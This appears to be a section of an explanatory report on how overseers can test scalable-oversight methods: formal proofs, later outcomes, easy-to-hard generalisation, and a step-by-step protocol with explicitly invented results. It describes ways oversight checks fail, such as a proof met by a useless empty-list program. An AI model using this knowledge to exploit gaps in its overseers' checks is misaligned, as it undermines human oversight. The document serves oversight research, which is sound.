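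For many tasks, mechanical labels are still much better than an unaided rater's impression. Their errors are also easier to correct, because other people can inspect a test, find the flaw and fix it for every later user. AI systems now make this easier, but a review that relies on models to flag suspicious labels may miss mistakes that the models share, as in the study of mislabelled test images.

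**Formal proofs** offer the strongest guarantee. A proof checker is a small program that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an untrusted model wrote the proof. The remaining risk is that the statement being proved leaves out something the overseer wants. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that sorts a list, and a proof that its output is always in alphabetical order. A useless program that always returns an empty list could be proved to meet this requirement, because the overseer forgot to say that the output must contain the original items.

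### Later outcomes

Some judgements can be checked against later outcomes. Researchers can test an idea by running the experiment, and they can check a forecast once enough time has passed to know whether the event happened. In the study by Si and colleagues, AI-written research ideas lost their early lead over human-written ones once researchers had carried them out.

Outcomes can take a long time to observe, and a single one may be weak evidence. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. An overseer has to collect many forecasts and check whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. To avoid waiting, the overseer can ask about events that have already happened but are more recent than the model's training data. This works only if the model cannot look up the answers.

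An overseer's decisions can also limit which outcomes anyone sees. If a model advises against a drug trial and the overseer follows its advice, nobody learns whether the drug would have worked. The overseer then sees results only for projects the model favoured, and can't estimate how many good ones it rejected. Carrying out a few rejected projects chosen at random would fix this, at a cost, but overseers shouldn't do so where a mistake could be catastrophic, such as when the model has warned that an experiment is dangerous.

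### From easy cases to hard ones

People can often judge the easier cases of a task even when they can't judge the hardest. An overseer could train a model on easy cases, then test it on harder ones whose answers are known from another source. If accuracy holds up as the cases get harder, the overseer has some reason to expect that it will also hold up on cases slightly harder than those tested.

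A chess experiment by Burns and colleagues shows how this reasoning can fail. They trained models on puzzles rated up to 900 or 1200. The models usually improved on harder puzzles too, often up to a rating of 1500 or more, but not on those rated 2000 or above. The intermediate gains are the most worrying result, because an overseer who had answers only for puzzles rated up to 1500 would have seen improvement at nearly every level and would probably have expected it to continue.

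The results looked better on language tasks. The same team had GPT-4 compare pairs of questions and say which was easier, trained models on the easiest 30% or 50% with correct labels, and tested them on harder ones. The models generalised well, but Burns and colleagues call these results preliminary. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as hard even when the extra text made them easier for small models. Ratings this noisy would put some hard questions in the "easy" training set, making the test less demanding than it seems.

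Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty more carefully by applying item response theory to thousands of language models' answers to questions from six datasets. This method, from educational testing, estimates how hard each question is from which test-takers get it right. Generalisation was often limited, and neither easy nor hard training data improved results consistently across the whole range of difficulty.

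Results also depend on the training method. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. Plain fine-tuning is the standard method in weak-to-strong experiments, so their results may be a poor guide to other training methods.

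Easy-to-hard testing is most useful for finding the difficulty at which a method starts to fail. The overseer should report accuracy separately at each difficulty level and include the hardest cases that have known answers. Measuring difficulty for both people and models also helps.

### A protocol for testing one method

The following procedure combines the most reliable signals above to help a developer decide whether to use the confidence loss instead of plain fine-tuning when training on imperfect labels.

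1. **Write down the decision rule.** The developer will adopt the confidence loss if, for both sizes of student, it raises accuracy by at least one point on average and lowers it by no more than two points on any dataset. The student must also beat its supervisor everywhere.
2. **Choose unrelated datasets.** They should differ in subject, in who made them and in how they made them. Five possibilities are science questions, checking programs, judging chess moves, checking steps in proofs, and saying whether an event will happen. The developer uses other datasets to develop the method and never looks at results on these five.
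3. **Choose at least two size gaps.** The supervisor stays the same and the student grows, for example from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, as would happen in real oversight.
4. **Collect labels from sources unlike the supervisor.** Experts working without AI answer the science questions, engineers write new program tests, a chess engine rates the moves, a proof checker verifies the proof steps, and public records settle the forecasts.
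5. **Audit a random sample of the labels.** The sample must include items that models pass as well as items they fail. If the supervisor is wrong on 30% of items and the labels on 5%, independent errors would coincide on about 1.5%, or 6 items in 400. If the auditors find 16, the labels share the supervisor's weaknesses and need replacing.
6. **Freeze the method.** The developer fixes the code, the loss weight, the stopping rule and all other settings, then gives a copy to someone outside the team.
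7. **Score everything once.** The outsider holds the labels, runs the scoring and publishes every result, including the raw accuracies of the supervisor, students and ceilings.

With three random seeds, this takes 60 trained students, 30 ceilings and 15 supervisors, which is affordable with small models. Here are some invented results, averaged over the seeds:

| Dataset | Supervisor | Smaller student, plain | Smaller student, confidence loss | Larger student, plain | Larger student, confidence loss |
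|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 65% | 74% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| Programs | 62% | 68% | 69% | 72% | 75% |
| Chess moves | 60% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 63% |
| Proof steps | 70% | 76% | 78% | 82% | 86% |
| Forecasts | 58% | 61% | 62% | 64% | 66% |

The confidence loss fails the rule because it lowers the larger student's chess score by 4 points. An average PGR would probably have made the method look like a clear success that improves with scale, since it raises scores by an average of 1.4 points for the smaller student and 2.4 for the larger one, and every student beats its supervisor.

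The developer may now suspect that the method is safe for everything except chess. These five datasets can't test that hypothesis, because the developer formed it from their results. Testing it requires new datasets, including some that share whatever feature of chess the developer thinks caused the failure. A repaired method also needs new datasets, since scoring it on the same labels would begin to turn the test set into a validation set.

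With small changes, the protocol can test other oversight methods. For debate or critiques, the two size gaps would be between the judge and the debaters, and the baseline would be the judge alone. Human judges should be people who will do the job in practice, with the time and tools they will have.

### Questions that nothing can yet answer

Every signal above depends on some way to check the answer. Sandwiching needs an expert, a program test needs a clear requirement, and an outcome has to arrive in time to be useful. Some of the questions people would most like to ask a superhuman model have none of these. For example, nobody can currently check whether a plan for governing AI will still look wise in fifty years, or whether a model's account of its own reasons is complete.

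When a method is meant for questions we can't answer, an overseer can test it on questions we can answer and argue that the difference doesn't matter. The chess results show how weak that argument can be, even within a single game with exact rules. Partial checks would help a little, because specialists can rule out some answers and two contradictory answers can't both be right. An answer that passes these checks may still be wrong, and no current procedure can give the probability of that.
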